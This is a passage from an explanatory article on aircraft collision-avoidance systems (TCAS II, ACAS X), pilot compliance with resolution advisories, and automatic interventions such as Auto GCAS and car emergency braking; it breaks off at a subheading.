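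The safety benefit depends heavily on which encounters are simulated. With TCAS II, a near mid-air collision is almost 190 times as likely in the SA01 set as in LLCEM. SA01 was probably designed around a known weakness of TCAS, since a European encounter model from 2005 was "focused on issue SA01a". The 54% reduction in SA01 shows that ACAS Xa handles a difficult class of conflict much better than TCAS II, but collisions in ordinary traffic would not necessarily fall by half. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015), published while the system was still in development, reported a 59% reduction in collision risk but did not name the encounters.

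Sampling error is a smaller problem. In the LLCEM set, the probabilities imply about 1,300 near mid-air collisions with TCAS II and 1,040 with ACAS Xa. If all encounters had equal weight and each system had flown its own sample, the 95% range for the 20% improvement would be roughly 13% to 27%. Flying both systems through the same encounters should narrow that range, but unequal weights could widen it.

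The alert figures have a different weakness, because they come from TRAMS, a network of 21 radars that records an encounter when TCAS issues a resolution advisory (Londner and Moss, 2017, *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*). If TCAS II did not alert in an encounter where ACAS Xa would have, the encounter was not recorded. The 52% reduction therefore includes the alerts that ACAS Xa removes but omits some of those it might add.

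### What flight tests added

The FAA flew a prototype of ACAS Xa through more than 120 encounter scenarios in 2013. Over two major rounds of development flights, the team flew 279 scripted encounters. These were not a fair sample of real conflicts, because the crews could fly only geometries that kept the aircraft safely apart throughout. Even a fair sample of 279 encounters with no failures would have shown only that the failure probability was below about 1.1% per encounter, which is about 50 times the probability that simulation gives for TCAS II in the LLCEM set.

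Engineers also used the flights to check their simulations, comparing them with the recorded data and correcting the models where the two differed. A few hundred real encounters can be enough to expose an error in the sensor model that would otherwise be repeated across millions of simulated ones. The engineers also found performance problems to fix and learned from the pilots which alerts were unsatisfactory.

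Later, pilots flew ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, using airline-type operations in ordinary traffic to test what scripted encounters could not. The evaluation led to changes in the traffic advisory logic and adjustments to the tracker. A similar programme for TCAS in regular service had found surveillance problems and prompted several changes to the alerts, including a higher low-altitude limit.

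Monitoring continues after approval. Every time TCAS or ACAS X issues a resolution advisory, it broadcasts a report of the advisory and the intruder. The FAA and other organisations collect these reports and use them to find procedures or airspace layouts that trigger unnecessary alerts.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Random simulation estimates how often failures happen but is inefficient for finding out how they happen. Adaptive stress testing searches for failures directly. Lee and colleagues, members of the ACAS X validation team, developed the method to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near mid-air collision.

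The search program controls the random numbers that determine what the pilots do when they have no advisory to follow. It simulates an encounter, scores the outcome, and uses the scores to decide which sequences to explore further. In simplified form, the score is

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t) + \begin{cases} R & \text{if there is a near mid-air collision} \\ -d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p(x_t)$ is the probability density of the random event at step *t*, *R* is a reward for finding a failure, and *d* is the aircraft's miss distance. The miss distance guides the search towards closer encounters before it has found any failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the sequences that fail, the more plausible ones score higher. Without the log-probability term, the search would return mostly implausible failures, such as pilots swerving into each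 other at the last second.

The method doesn't need access to the system's internal logic. The team used a compiled copy of an ACAS X prototype from the FAA and searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, running 2,000 simulations for each. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In a separate comparison with limited computing time on a laptop, ordinary random simulation found none. Because the search was designed to make the system fail, the 18% is the search's success rate, not an estimate of risk.

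Several of the failures depended on timing. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had told a pilot to climb but before the pilot responded. The pilot therefore began the climb from below the intruder, and ACAS X reversed the advisory too late. In others, one aircraft turned sharply and shortened the time to closest approach, or suddenly climbed or descended towards the other as they were about to pass. Some simulated pilots flew the wrong way during the response delay, but ACAS X resolved most of those cases.

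Lee and colleagues judged the sudden manoeuvres too rare to justify the extra alerts that earlier warnings would cause. They also noted that their simulator omitted the effect of traffic advisories. These advisories should make a real pilot less likely to turn or climb into a nearby aircraft.

A search of 100 three-aircraft encounters found 25 failures. Aircraft coordinate in pairs, and one that receives conflicting instructions from two others normally stays level while they climb or descend around it. The search also found a more serious problem: in rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting instructions, held the same vertical rate and converged without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

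The team then ran ACAS X and TCAS II side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. It kept the ten best-scoring sequences for each of 2,700 starting encounters. It found 28 sequences from 10 starting encounters in which only ACAS X failed, and 39 sequences from 22 starting encounters in which only TCAS II failed.

In one of the ACAS X failures, the aircraft were moving vertically towards each other at more than 70 feet per second each. During a five-second response delay, they would close by 700 feet. ACAS X told both crews to level off, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the crews could comply. It then strengthened each instruction in the same direction, which brought the aircraft back together. TCAS II issued no advisory in the matching simulation, and the aircraft passed safely, so ACAS X appears to have induced this near mid-air collision. Lee and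 colleagues link such cases to ACAS X's practice of alerting late, which also eliminates many unnecessary alerts.

TCAS II failed to prevent a simulated collision between two aircraft flying almost head-on at nearly the same altitude. It issued its first advisories just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so obeying them brought the aircraft closer. It then reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed in altitude again before the pilots responded, and collided on the third crossing. ACAS X alerted slightly earlier and kept its original advisories. Better tracking may explain the difference, because both systems have to estimate the intruder's vertical rate from altitudes reported in steps of 25 feet.

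All these searches assumed perfect sensor readings and pilots who always complied after a fixed delay, so they could not find failures that require a bad measurement or an uncooperative crew. Unlike a formal proof, a search that finds no failures also does not rule them out.

### When real encounters differ from the model

The risk ratio depends on the mix of encounters rather than their number. LLCEM omits approaches to parallel runways, so simulations based on it cannot test how a system behaves there. One US analysis found that 12% of TCAS resolution advisories occur during these approaches.

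The 2022 study by Katz and colleagues shows how much the mix of encounters can change a comparison between systems. They compared systems that advised turns or vertical manoeuvres with a prototype that told pilots to speed up or slow down. In LLCEM encounters, the speed system's risk ratios were 6 to 69 times as high as the others'. In encounters with a hovering helicopter, its ratio was 0.209, against 0.172 for turns and 0.028 for vertical manoeuvres. Turning lost most of its advantage over changing speed because a hovering helicopter had to accelerate to 30 knots before it turned.

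Londner and Moss varied the pilots and the intruder's equipment. They simulated TCAS II in 3,976,080 weighted LLCEM encounters, first against an aircraft with TCAS II and then against one with only a transponder. For each type of intruder, they compared four models of whether pilots obey:

- Every pilot responds to every advisory.
- Pilots respond in 86% of encounters, whatever the advisory.
- Pilots respond in 66% of encounters that begin with "Climb" or "Descend", and in all others.
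- The probability of responding to "Climb" or "Descend" varies with the encounter, according to a model fitted to radar recordings, and pilots respond in all other encounters.

The risk ratio rose from each model to the next. The first increase is unsurprising because compliance falls. The 66% in the third model is the average of the individual probabilities in the fourth. Risk still rose between these two models because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where a collision was most likely without TCAS.

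A small invented example shows the effect. Half of all encounters have a 10% chance of ending in a near mid-air collision without the system, and pilots respond in 50% of them. The other half have a 2% chance, and pilots respond in 82%. Obeying always prevents the collision. The average response is 66%, which suggests a risk ratio of 0.34. The true ratio is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.02 \times 0.18}{0.10 + 0.02} \approx 0.45$$

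The simulations by Londner and Moss probably still understate the effect of poor responses. Simulated pilots who responded used the standard delay and acceleration, and the researchers had to assume full compliance in every encounter that began with some other advisory, such as an instruction to level off.

A small amount of pilot non-compliance can use up the whole safety margin. Suppose that TCAS II has a risk ratio of 0.125 against an unequipped aircraft when every pilot responds, and that an ignored advisory leaves the risk unchanged. The ratio exceeds ICAO's limit of 0.18 once pilots ignore advisories in encounters that account for just over 6% of the risk without TCAS.

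## Designing for the pilot who must respond

TCAS II meets its safety limits in simulation only if nearly all pilots respond to its instructions in the way its logic was designed for. Recordings of real traffic show that many crews respond later or more gently, and some do not respond at all.

### The response the logic expects

TCAS II is designed for a pilot who responds to a first resolution advisory after five seconds, with an acceleration of 0.25 *g*. The response to a later change in the advisory is expected after 2.5 seconds, with an acceleration of 0.35 *g* if the change is a reversal or an increased rate. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), a guide for airlines, uses the same figures to assess crews.

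A quarter of *g* changes the vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute every second. An aircraft in level flight reaches the 1,500 feet per minute that "Climb" requires about eight seconds after the advisory, and one descending at 1,500 feet per minute needs about 11 seconds. If the crew is already obeying a "Descend" advisory and TCAS II reverses it, the same change from descent to climb should take only seven seconds, because the logic is designed for a quicker and firmer response to a reversal.

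The guide recommends small pitch changes of 2 degrees at Mach 0.80, 4 degrees at 250 knots below 10,000 feet, and 5 to 7 degrees on approach.

### A year of European radar data

An aircraft's transponder reports each resolution advisory to radar stations on the ground. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, used these reports to assess pilots' responses over 12 months in the busy airspace of western and central Europe. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) covers more than nine million flight hours and 1,256 first advisories, or about one every 7,200 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every ten years.

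The researchers left out advisories that lasted less than eight seconds, since the crew may not have had time to respond. Of the remaining 1,176, they could not assess 144 because the radar message did not include the vertical speed limit. They classified the other 1,032 by the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory, a test they call Method A. For two common advisories, the thresholds are:

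| Classification | "Climb" | "Level Off" during a climb |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | Climbing at 1,201–2,200 ft/min | Between descending at 500 and climbing at 300 ft/min |
| Too weak | Climbing at 0–1,200 ft/min | Climbing at 301–500 ft/min |
| Opposite | Descending | Climbing faster than 500 ft/min |
| Excessive | Climbing faster than 2,200 ft/min | Descending faster than 500 ft/min |

By this test, crews followed 38% of advisories and flew opposite to 34%. But the second figure can include crews who responded correctly. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS II tells the crew to level off. A pilot who responds exactly as the logic assumes waits five seconds, then reduces the climb rate by about 1,450 feet per minute over the next three seconds. The aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, so Method A classifies the response as opposite.

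Michalski and Drozdowski found that in most of the "opposite" responses to "Level Off" during a climb, the crews were levelling off, but too late for the test. The researchers therefore added Method B, which compares the change in vertical speed with the change the assumed pilot would have achieved by then, and allows an error of 300 feet per minute.

| Response | Method A, 8 s | Method A, 12 s | Method A, 16 s | Method B, 8 s | Method B, 12 s |
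|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 58% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 11% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | Not separate | Not separate | Not separate | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 20% | 4% | 11% |

Method B reduced the number of opposite responses at eight seconds from 348 to 10. Even so, only just over half of the crews complied fully. The first edition of the study, published in 2020, used only Method A. When it came out, the international associations of pilots and air traffic controllers said the trend of non-compliance "remains alarming", according to FlightGlobal.

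Results under Method A improved at 12 seconds partly because crews had more time and partly because the sample was smaller, since 172 of the advisories had ended by then. Excessive responses also increased, which suggests that some crews who started late then overshot.

Radar also times pilots imprecisely. The antenna receives the advisory only when it next sweeps past the aircraft, so the measurement at eight seconds may come up to 11 seconds after the crew heard the instruction (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020, *What's Going On Up There?*). That delay makes crews look quicker than they were. The software that smooths the radar tracks can make them look slower, because it may lag behind a change in vertical speed.

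### Which advisories crews fly badly

Compliance was lowest for "Climb" and "Descend". Under Method B, crews followed 30% of "Climb" advisories and 34% of "Descend" advisories after eight seconds, compared with 63% of "Level Off" advisories. Of 38 aircraft that were in level flight when told to climb or descend, only two complied fully and 24 made no measurable response.

Above 29,000 feet, where crews are less likely to see the other aircraft, they followed only 11 of 68 "Climb" and "Descend" advisories under Method A. The common explanation that crews at low altitude can see the other aircraft and decide not to maneuver may be true of some, but it does not fit this high-altitude result.

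Airline crews followed 59% of advisories under Method B, compared with 40% for business aircraft crews. Embraer regional jets had the highest rate of any aircraft group, but many groups were too small to compare reliably.

Later advisories come when the first manoeuvre is not working or has already worked. Under Method A, crews correctly flew nine of the 29 that called for a climb or descent, including reversals. Most later advisories were instructions to level off once there was enough separation, and the response was excessive in 46% of those. Michalski and Drozdowski suggest that these pilots hesitated to reduce their vertical speed because they wanted to be sure of enough vertical separation.

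The effect on safety is harder to measure. In close encounters with a single "Climb" advisory, the average vertical separation was 625 feet when crews followed it and 297 feet when they did not respond. For "Descend", the averages were 393 and 250 feet. But crews followed the advisory in only seven of these encounters, so the averages could easily change with more data.

Londner and Moss used a more lenient test on US radar data from 2008 to 2016. They counted a crew as responding if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds. In 80,955 encounters that began with "Climb" or "Descend", 56% of crews passed. Only 29% passed when the advisory told them to reverse an existing climb or descent.

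Approaches to parallel runways explain some of the low figure. Without them, the response rate was 62%. In 92% of the cases where crews on those approaches did not respond, the advisory was "Climb", and obeying it would have meant abandoning the landing. US guidance at the time also allowed crews to disregard an advisory if they definitely had the other aircraft in sight and could keep clear of it.

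Flight recorder data could answer many of the timing questions. Airlines use it to check their own crews, but Drozdowski and Michalski say the airlines typically do not share the results. IATA, the airlines' trade association, pools flight data from participating airlines. Its guide with EUROCONTROL reports 2,434 resolution advisories between January 2017 and October 2021, but not how the crews responded to them.

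Neither radar study could determine why individual crews deviated. The guide lists the main reasons given for non-compliance: the aircraft was close to the ground, the crew misunderstood the advisory or thought TCAS II was faulty, or the crew preferred a controller's instruction or its own avoiding manoeuvre. Each reason needs a different remedy, and the guide does not report how common each one is.

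### When the controller gives a different instruction

On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing away from Tokyo towards a DC-10 of the same airline. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but gave the 747's flight number. The 747's crew began to descend. TCAS II then told the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend, but the 747's captain continued down, so both aircraft were descending towards each other. He avoided a collision by diving below the DC-10 when he saw it. The aircraft passed about 135 metres apart, and the manoeuvre injured about 100 people on the 747.

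Seventeen months later, on 1 July 2002, the same conflict of instructions led to a collision over Überlingen. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were both at 36,000 feet. The controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS II issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew continued to descend, and the controller, who did not know about the advisories, repeated his instruction. The 757's crew followed their advisory, so both aircraft were descending when they collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

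The controller's instruction to descend would have worked if the 757 had stayed level. But TCAS II units coordinate their advisories, so once the Tupolev received "Climb", its crew could expect the other aircraft to descend. The Tupolev instead descended into the space that TCAS II had assigned to the 757. Flying opposite to an advisory is worse than ignoring it and staying level, because it cancels the other crew's half of the planned separation as well as losing one's own.

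Operating documents at the time were inconsistent about whether a resolution advisory or a controller's instruction took priority. After the 2001 incident, Japan asked ICAO to give resolution advisories priority, but ICAO did not clarify its procedures until late 2003, after Überlingen. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre against it.

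Under a matching rule for controllers, once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that it is clear of the conflict. But pilots have to fly the manoeuvre before reporting the advisory, and in those seconds a controller who does not know that TCAS II has intervened may give a contrary instruction. The crew may then wrongly assume that the controller knows about the advisory and has found a better solution.

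The automatic report to ground radar does not fully close this gap either, because it can arrive several seconds late and omits some details of the advisory.

IATA and EUROCONTROL also warn against giving priority to visual contact. The aircraft the crew can see may not be the one that triggered the advisory, or there may be a second aircraft.

### Two faults corrected in version 7.1

Version 7.0 of TCAS II could reverse an advisory, but it did not do so in every encounter that needed a reversal. European analysts had identified a weakness in the reversal logic, which they called SA01, before the collision over Überlingen showed its consequences. If one crew flew against its advisory, both aircraft could climb or descend together at nearly the same height while TCAS II left its original advisories unchanged.

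TCAS II version 7.1 checks whether the aircraft are moving apart as the advisories require. If one crew is not complying and the aircraft remain close in height, it can reverse the complying crew's advisory and change the other crew's advisory to match. At Überlingen, it would have told the 757 to climb and the Tupolev to keep descending.

A reversal still takes time, because TCAS II must wait at least five seconds before issuing one, and the crew that obeyed the first advisory then has to undo a manoeuvre it has just started. The logic also has to distinguish a crew that is disobeying from one that is slow to respond. If it reverses the advisory too early, it may do so just as the slow crew begins to follow it.

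The second fault was in the wording. In version 7.0, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" was the instruction to reduce a climb or descent. The same words covered limits of 2,000, 1,000, 500 and zero feet per minute, so the pilot had to read the required value from the instrument. The phrase did not specify whether to increase or reduce the rate, and some pilots increased it.

Analysts found these errors by monitoring version 7.0 in service. In several cases, pilots started to manoeuvre in the wrong direction, although most corrected themselves within seconds. The errors occurred across many aircraft types and operators, which suggests a problem with the design rather than with a few badly trained crews.

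Version 7.1 replaced all of these instructions with "Level off, level off". The required vertical speed is now always zero, so the crew no longer has to choose between four values. Pilots must sometimes change their vertical speed more than the geometry requires. For example, a pilot climbing at 3,000 feet per minute must now stop climbing, even if slowing to 1,000 would have been enough.

The European study is consistent with an improvement. It assumed that all aircraft had version 7.1, and Method B found only one opposite response among 759 "Level Off" advisories. However, the study did not compare versions, and a check after eight seconds can miss a pilot who briefly moves the wrong way and then corrects.

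Crews waited years for the changes. RTCA published the standard for version 7.1 in 2008, six years after Überlingen. The European Union required it on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones from December 2015. ICAO's deadline for existing aircraft was January 2017. An ambiguous phrase can therefore remain in cockpits for most of a decade, even if it is easy to rewrite.

### Nuisance alerts and trust

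People who hear many unneeded alarms may stop responding to real ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Most resolution advisories occur when the aircraft are already safely separated, so this effect is an obvious possible cause of poor compliance.

Laboratory experiments support the effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real, depending on the group. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were real, instead of responding to all or none. With the invented detector from earlier, for which 9% of alerts were real, a person who responded to 9% of the alerts at random would act on about nine of the 99 detected hazards.

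A person can misuse a warning system by ignoring its alerts, or by taking its silence as proof that there is no danger and no longer looking for it. Researchers call acting on an alert "compliance" and depending on the system's silence "reliance". In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, and missed hazards should reduce reliance.

Compliance and reliance are not independent in practice. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students track a target while an automated aid helped them monitor a second system. Frequent false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while frequent missed failures seemed to reduce only reliance. False alarms also harmed overall performance more than misses did.

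Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) found no comparable effect among working air traffic controllers. They examined 495 conflict alerts at US centres that handle traffic between airports. Of these alerts, 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% between centres. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more of the true ones or responded later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded.

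The difference probably arises because the controllers could judge the conflict for themselves on a radar display, while the students had little information besides the alarm. An unanswered alert may therefore mean that the controller distrusts the alerts or has already dealt with the problem. The NTSB's finding that controllers at terminal facilities did not respond to 44% of conflict alerts is ambiguous in the same way.

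Pilots are in a different position from either group. Traffic advisories and the display give them some idea of the conflict, but they usually have too little time to check a resolution advisory by eye. They also receive too few resolution advisories to learn from experience how often these are justified. A pilot who gets one every ten years probably forms an opinion of them mainly from training and colleagues' accounts. None of these studies measures how that opinion affects pilots' responses to TCAS II, so the cry-wolf effect is a plausible but unproven explanation for the European results.

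Over-reliance on silence is also hard to observe, but it could become dangerous when a crew has set TCAS II to issue traffic advisories only. In a 14-day European sample of 122,068 airline flights, 696 flew at or above 10,000 feet for at least five minutes in this mode. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of these crews had selected it by mistake. The display still shows nearby traffic, so the crew may not realise that no instruction will come. In standby mode the display is empty, so the mistake is easier to spot.

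On another 1,715 flights, or 1.4%, TCAS II was not operating at all. Rules in most of Europe allow an aircraft to fly for up to ten days with the equipment out of service.

### Presenting the alert

US certification rules for large aircraft rank alerts by how soon the crew must act. A warning requires an immediate response and is red. A caution requires immediate awareness and a later response, and is amber or yellow. Lower-ranking alerts may use other colours, but not red or green. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing. The rules restrict other uses of red and amber in the cockpit so that crews continue to associate those colours with urgency.

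The colours of TCAS II follow this ranking, with yellow for a traffic advisory and red for a resolution advisory. The wording of its instructions also matters. Unlike "Climb" and "Level off", "Monitor vertical speed" does not name an action, and its display shows only the forbidden rates in red, with no green band. It is meant for a crew that can continue as it is, provided it does not climb or descend too fast.

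The advisory "Maintain vertical speed" also requires the pilot to work out what to do. On 14 October 2016, two Dash 8 airliners converged near Sudbury, Ontario, at about 4,000 feet, and both crews received resolution advisories. One captain received an instruction to maintain vertical speed but manoeuvred against it. The aircraft came within 0.4 nautical miles of each other at the same altitude. Investigators found that the captain's simulator training had covered climbs, descents and reversals, but not this advisory.

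ACAS Xa removes that phrase. If the aircraft is already climbing and should continue, the crew hears "Climb, climb". The pilot learns the direction immediately from the words and reads the required rate from the instrument. But a pilot who reacts to the words alone may climb faster than necessary.

The direction also has to be easy to see. The red and green bands on the vertical speed indicator show the vertical speed the pilot must achieve, but the pilot controls the aircraft by changing its pitch. Some aircraft therefore also display a pitch command, so the pilot doesn't have to work out which pitch will produce that speed. On others, the autopilot can fly the advisory.

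When several warnings occur together, the crew needs a fixed order of priority. Stall, wind shear and terrain warnings come before a TCAS II resolution advisory. A terrain or wind shear warning automatically switches TCAS II to traffic advisories only, so the crew does not hear "Descend" from TCAS II and "Pull up" from another system at the same time. A stall warning does not trigger this switch, so the pilot has to rely on training to apply the priority.

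### Training and feedback

IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend simulator training that covers every resolution advisory and, if possible, begins without warning. A pilot who expects the alert can prepare the response, so five seconds to respond seems like plenty. On an ordinary flight, the same pilot may be talking to a controller or preparing to level off when the alert comes.

Training should also teach pilots what not to do. Some have turned or changed their vertical speed after a traffic advisory alone, and this sometimes reduced separation or created a conflict with a third aircraft. Others have responded to a resolution advisory so sharply that they risked injuring people in the cabin.

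Pilots can also prevent some alerts. In the European data, 65% of first advisories were instructions to level off, typically given to an aircraft climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude. ICAO recommends slowing to 1,500 feet per minute or less in the last 1,000 feet when the crew knows of traffic at the next level. The international controllers' association advises its members not to require a fast climb or descent all the way to the assigned altitude unless necessary, because the pilot then can't slow down.

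Airlines can use flight recorder data to check each response, including how soon the pilot moved the controls and whether the first movement was in the right direction. IATA and EUROCONTROL suggest that a safety manager then replay the encounter with both pilots as a learning exercise. If the crew has not reported the event, normally only the person who protects pilots' identities in the data programme can contact them.

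This review can distinguish causes that look the same on radar. A pilot who misunderstood "Level off" needs different help from one who understood it but preferred the controller's instruction. If the autopilot could fly the advisory, the analyst should also find out whether the crew disconnected it, and why.

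## Letting the system act without the operator

In the European radar data, little more than half of crews fully complied with their resolution advisories. Training can raise that share. A designer can also connect the warning system to the controls, so that the manoeuvre no longer depends on how quickly a person responds. But then nobody filters out wrong warnings, unless the operator has time to notice the mistake and override the system.

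### When acting beats warning

The choice depends mainly on how much time is left, how reliably the operator responds, how much harm a wrong manoeuvre does, and whether the operator can override it. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real when the system triggers, *q* the probability that a warned operator avoids it, and *e* the probability that an automatic manoeuvre avoids it. Acting is better than warning when

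$$p\,(e-q)\,C_{miss} > (1-p)\,C_{wrong}$$

$C_{wrong}$ is the extra harm from a wrong manoeuvre compared with a wrong warning. Suppose a missed hazard does 1,000 times that much harm and the automatic manoeuvre works 95% of the time. If warned operators succeed 55% of the time, the system should act whenever *p* is above about 0.25%, but if they succeed 94% of the time, it should act only when *p* is above 9%.

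Short notice lowers *q*, and an easy override lowers $C_{wrong}$. Waiting raises *p*, because an attentive operator will usually have dealt with a real hazard already or will know that there isn't one. But if the system waits too long, *e* also falls.

| System | Time left when it acts | Operator it must allow for | Cost of a wrong action | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot flying a resolution advisory | Usually 15–35 s | Alert, but perhaps slow or too gentle | Aircraft leaves its assigned altitude | Disconnect the autopilot |
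| F-16 automatic ground-collision avoidance | Almost none | Distracted, disoriented or unconscious | Unwanted climb during a mission | Override control in the cockpit |
| Automatic emergency braking | About 1–2 s | Inattentive | Hard braking, with a risk of being hit from behind | Accelerator or steering |
| Emergency landing system | Minutes | Incapacitated | Unplanned landing and disrupted traffic | Disconnect the autopilot |

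### Autopilots that fly the advisory

On most airliners, a pilot who hears the advisory "Climb" disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. According to FlightGlobal, the pilot must also switch attention to the vertical speed indicator, a relatively unfamiliar instrument for such a precise manoeuvre, and often over-reacts. Airbus therefore sends the advisory to the autopilot and to the flight director, the crosshairs on the main display that pilots already use for guidance. The autopilot flies the advisory if it is on; otherwise, the pilot follows the crosshairs.

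The aircraft starts to manoeuvre within 3 to 5 seconds and accelerates at 0.15 to 0.25 *g*, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*. When the advisory ends, the autopilot returns the aircraft to the altitude the crew had selected. The low-altitude inhibits still apply, so the coupling would not have helped the airliner in the Washington collision.

Coupling offers only a small gain over the pilot TCAS II assumes, who waits five seconds and then accelerates at 0.25 *g*. In a climb from level flight to 1,500 feet per minute, the fastest coupled response ends up 50 feet higher than the assumed pilot's, and the slowest about 26 feet lower. Coupling matters much more when the real pilot differs from the assumed one. In the earlier example with closest approach 25 seconds away, a crew that never responds loses all 460 feet of the planned separation.

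SESAR's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011) reports a trial in Toulouse for Europe's air traffic research programme, in which automatic responses cut the delay to no more than four seconds. In a separate simulation study, SESAR found significant additional safety benefits when the response came within four seconds, regardless of what share of aircraft had the equipment or how well other pilots complied. An autopilot that takes the full five seconds falls just outside that range. Radar records of coupled and uncoupled aircraft would test the benefit in service better than trials and models do.

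Coupling requires less trust than the other three designs because the crew already has to obey the advisory. If the advisory were wrong, for example because of a faulty altitude report, an obedient crew would fly the same manoeuvre as the coupled system. Coupling adds risk when a pilot would have been right to refuse.

### Waiting until the last moment over terrain

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, has to work for pilots who cannot respond to a warning. On 5 May 2016, a foreign pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a manoeuvre. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him to recover. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system detected the coming crash, took over and rolled the aircraft upright.

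The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots would distrust and switch off a system that put aircraft in new danger or kept interrupting low-level flying. Where the last two requirements conflict, the designers accept a few collisions that an earlier trigger might have prevented.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says the system uses GPS and a digital terrain database and starts the recovery "at the last instant". To find that instant, the computer repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares it with the terrain. It acts when that path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground.

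The height this takes depends on speed, dive angle and how hard the aircraft can pull. At a constant speed *v*, an aircraft that pulls *n* times gravity out of a dive at angle θ loses a height

$$h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{n-\cos\theta}{n-1}\right)$$

An aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 485 knots loses about 690 feet during a 5 *g* pull-up. If it needs a second to roll upright first, it loses another 410 feet. The recovery must then start about 1,100 feet above the ground, plus the safety margin.

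A warning that gave the pilot five seconds to react would have to sound 2,050 feet higher. Fighter pilots often dive through that height on purpose, so many of those warnings would be nuisance alerts. By 1,100 feet, a pilot who meant to pull out would normally have started to. An airliner's terrain system can warn much earlier because airliners have no reason to dive toward the ground.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, but the summary is undated, so the total may now be higher. Defence Blog reported an earlier count of nine aircraft and ten pilots. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. The late trigger makes this easier, because if the pilot has done nothing by a second or two before recovery becomes impossible, a crash is very likely without intervention.

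AFRL also attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. Together, these figures imply that the system could prevent nearly three quarters of F-16 deaths. The 98% figure describes what the design can do, and confirming it would require a count of the crashes that still happened as well as the saves. The count of saves also doesn't show how often the system pulled up when the pilot did not need it, which is the test of the first two requirements.

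### Braking for the driver

Far more evidence exists for automatic emergency braking. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a joint project of carmakers and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. Its *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found 49% fewer crashes in which the equipped car hit the vehicle ahead. The reduction grew from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models.

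Researchers do not know how far each car drove or how many dangerous situations it met, so they compare crashes that automatic braking should prevent with control crashes it should not affect, such as being hit from behind. If cars without automatic braking have 1,000 of each kind, and cars with it have 510 of the first kind for every 1,000 control crashes, the estimated reduction in the first kind is 49%.

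When the control crashes are cars hit from behind, the method can make a harm look like a benefit. Suppose that, without automatic braking, a group of cars would have 1,000 crashes into vehicles ahead and 1,000 in which they are hit from behind. If automatic braking prevents 46% of the first kind, but unnecessary braking increases the second kind by 5%, the counts become 540 and 1,050, and the estimated reduction is 49% instead of 46%. The example is invented, and a 5% increase may be far too high, but ruling out the effect requires a separate count of unnecessary braking.

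Later the same year, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) put the reduction at 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries. Among cars that also brake for pedestrians, frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle fell by only 8.5%. The estimated reduction in fatal and serious crashes of this kind was 10%, but the sample was too small for statistical significance.

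Both studies counted equipment fitted at the factory, whether or not the driver had switched it off, so a system that is switched on may do better than these averages. Every car with automatic braking also had a collision warning, so the 49% measures their combined effect, and some of those drivers may have braked in response to the warning.

Lane-keeping equipment allows a more direct comparison of warning with acting. In the injury study by PARTS, cars that only warned the driver of drifting out of the lane had no significant reduction in single-vehicle crashes off the road. Cars that could also steer back into the lane had 5.3% fewer of these crashes, and 9.2% fewer with moderate or worse injuries. This is not a controlled test, because the cars may have differed in other ways, but it isolates the effect of the automatic action better than any other comparison in the data.

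#### Why high speeds are harder

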